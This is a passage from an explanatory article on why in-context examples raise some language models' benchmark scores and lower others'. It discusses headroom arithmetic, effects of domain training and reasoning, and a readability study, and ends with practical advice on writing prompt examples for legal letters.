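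Another explanation starts from the room left to improve. Suppose examples correct a share f of the answers that a model would otherwise get wrong, and spoil a share b of those it would get right. If the model's accuracy without examples is a, then

change = f(1 − a) − b·a

The change is negative whenever a is greater than f / (f + b). With invented values of f = 0.20 and b = 0.02, the same examples have these effects (points):

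| Score without examples | Gained | Spoiled | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | +11.6 | −0.8 | +10.8 |
| 79 | +4.2 | −1.6 | +2.6 |
| 96 | +0.8 | −1.9 | −1.1 |

With these numbers, examples help every model that scores below 91 percent and hurt every model above it. This could explain, without reference to reasoning training, why examples raised GPT-4's MedQA score from 78.9 percent and lowered o1-preview's from 96.0. o1-preview missed only about 51 questions, and Nori and colleagues suspect that some of those have wrong or ambiguous answer keys, which would leave even less room for improvement.

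A lack of room for improvement doesn't explain the results on AIME, where R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 42 percent without examples and lower with them. It can turn a small gain into a small loss, but it can't produce a drop of 16 or 35 points.

Fei and colleagues suggested that domain training caused the fall in legal models' scores in LawBench. If so, a legal model should respond worse to examples than the general model it was built from, and mixing general instructions into the legal training should prevent this. Nobody seems to have tested either prediction directly.

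Nguyen and colleagues provide indirect support. They also trained small networks from scratch on the task with five hidden numbers, and half of the training prompts included a hint, a set of numbers that pointed to the hidden ones. When one in ten hints during training had been about the wrong task, the networks still gave hints about 88 percent of full weight in a test where every hint was right, and they gained only 60 percent of the available benefit. A legal model trained mostly on questions without useful context could likewise learn to make little use of an example, though results from networks this small may not carry over to a legal chatbot.

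The last explanation is that developers have already trained into these models what the examples used to supply. For GPT-4, the reasoning in Medprompt's examples contributed more than any other component. A model that reasons well unprompted doesn't need that part, but the examples still lengthen the prompt and the model may copy from them. If this explanation is right, the gain from examples should shrink when the same model has reasoning switched on.

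In *Assessing Readability with LLMs*, Thieffry and Martinc (2026) asked five open models to assign texts to school grades or reading levels, and measured the correlation between the models' ranking of the texts and the official one (1 is perfect agreement). Giving the models one example per level instead of none raised the correlation by 0.080 when they answered directly and by 0.016 when they used their built-in reasoning. Thieffry and Martinc conclude that an example partly substitutes for reasoning.

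However, the comparison covers different sets of models. Four models answered directly, but only two of them could also reason natively. One of those two, GLM-4.7-Flash, gained only 0.005 from the first example when it answered directly, according to the published scores. The direct-answer gain came largely from the two models with no reasoning mode, so the gap may reflect differences between the models more than the effect of reasoning. The gap is also small compared with the variation between runs. When Thieffry and Martinc ran the same configuration twice on different hardware, the correlation changed by 0.049 without examples and by 0.122 with one.

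Other tests of the same prediction found no clear pattern. In *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, the reasoning and ordinary versions of Qwen3-VL gained about equally from examples. The small Gemma 4 model did better with reasoning on, and the large one showed no consistent difference. The examples corrected a tendency to answer from expectation instead of from the picture, which reasoning apparently does not remove.

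Reasoning may also make a model less likely to be misled by three unrepresentative examples, if the prompt also states the rule. In Nguyen and colleagues' number-guessing game, most models gave the written description the right weight only when they could reason. This evidence comes only from invented numbers.

### Examples that show a convention

Trained-in reasoning explains the different response only for examples that show how to think. A model cannot work out by reasoning a choice that somebody else made, such as where a school authority draws the line between grade 6 and grade 7, or how a firm words a refusal.

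The readability study shows both kinds of benefit. More examples soon stopped improving the models' ranking of texts by difficulty, which a reader can judge from the text. Their accuracy in naming the exact level kept rising on all four collections, up to the maximum of three examples per level. On WeeBit, a set of texts for five age groups, Gemma-3-27B's score for exact levels rose from 0.18 with no examples to 0.36, 0.47 and 0.54 with one, two and three per level (where 1 is perfect). Models that reasoned still benefited from these examples. For exact levels, models that answered directly gained only about 1.3 times as much from the first example as models that reasoned, compared with five times as much for ranking.

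A written definition supplies part of the same convention. When Thieffry and Martinc removed the definitions of the levels from the prompt, all four models that answered directly got worse at ranking, and Qwen3.5-9B's correlation fell from 0.598 to 0.465. Definitions also take fewer tokens than examples. Giving three examples for each of the 13 grades in the Slovenian textbooks put 39 documents in one prompt, and about a quarter of the textbook passages to be graded were cut short by the software in at least one configuration.

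For a law firm using a reasoning model, this suggests leaving worked reasoning out of the examples and keeping the labels, the paragraph order and the form of the final answer, which the model cannot work out on its own. Newer models pay close attention to details, so the examples need care. If all three sample letters give the client 14 days to reply, the model may put the same deadline in the fourth letter even when the new case has a different one.
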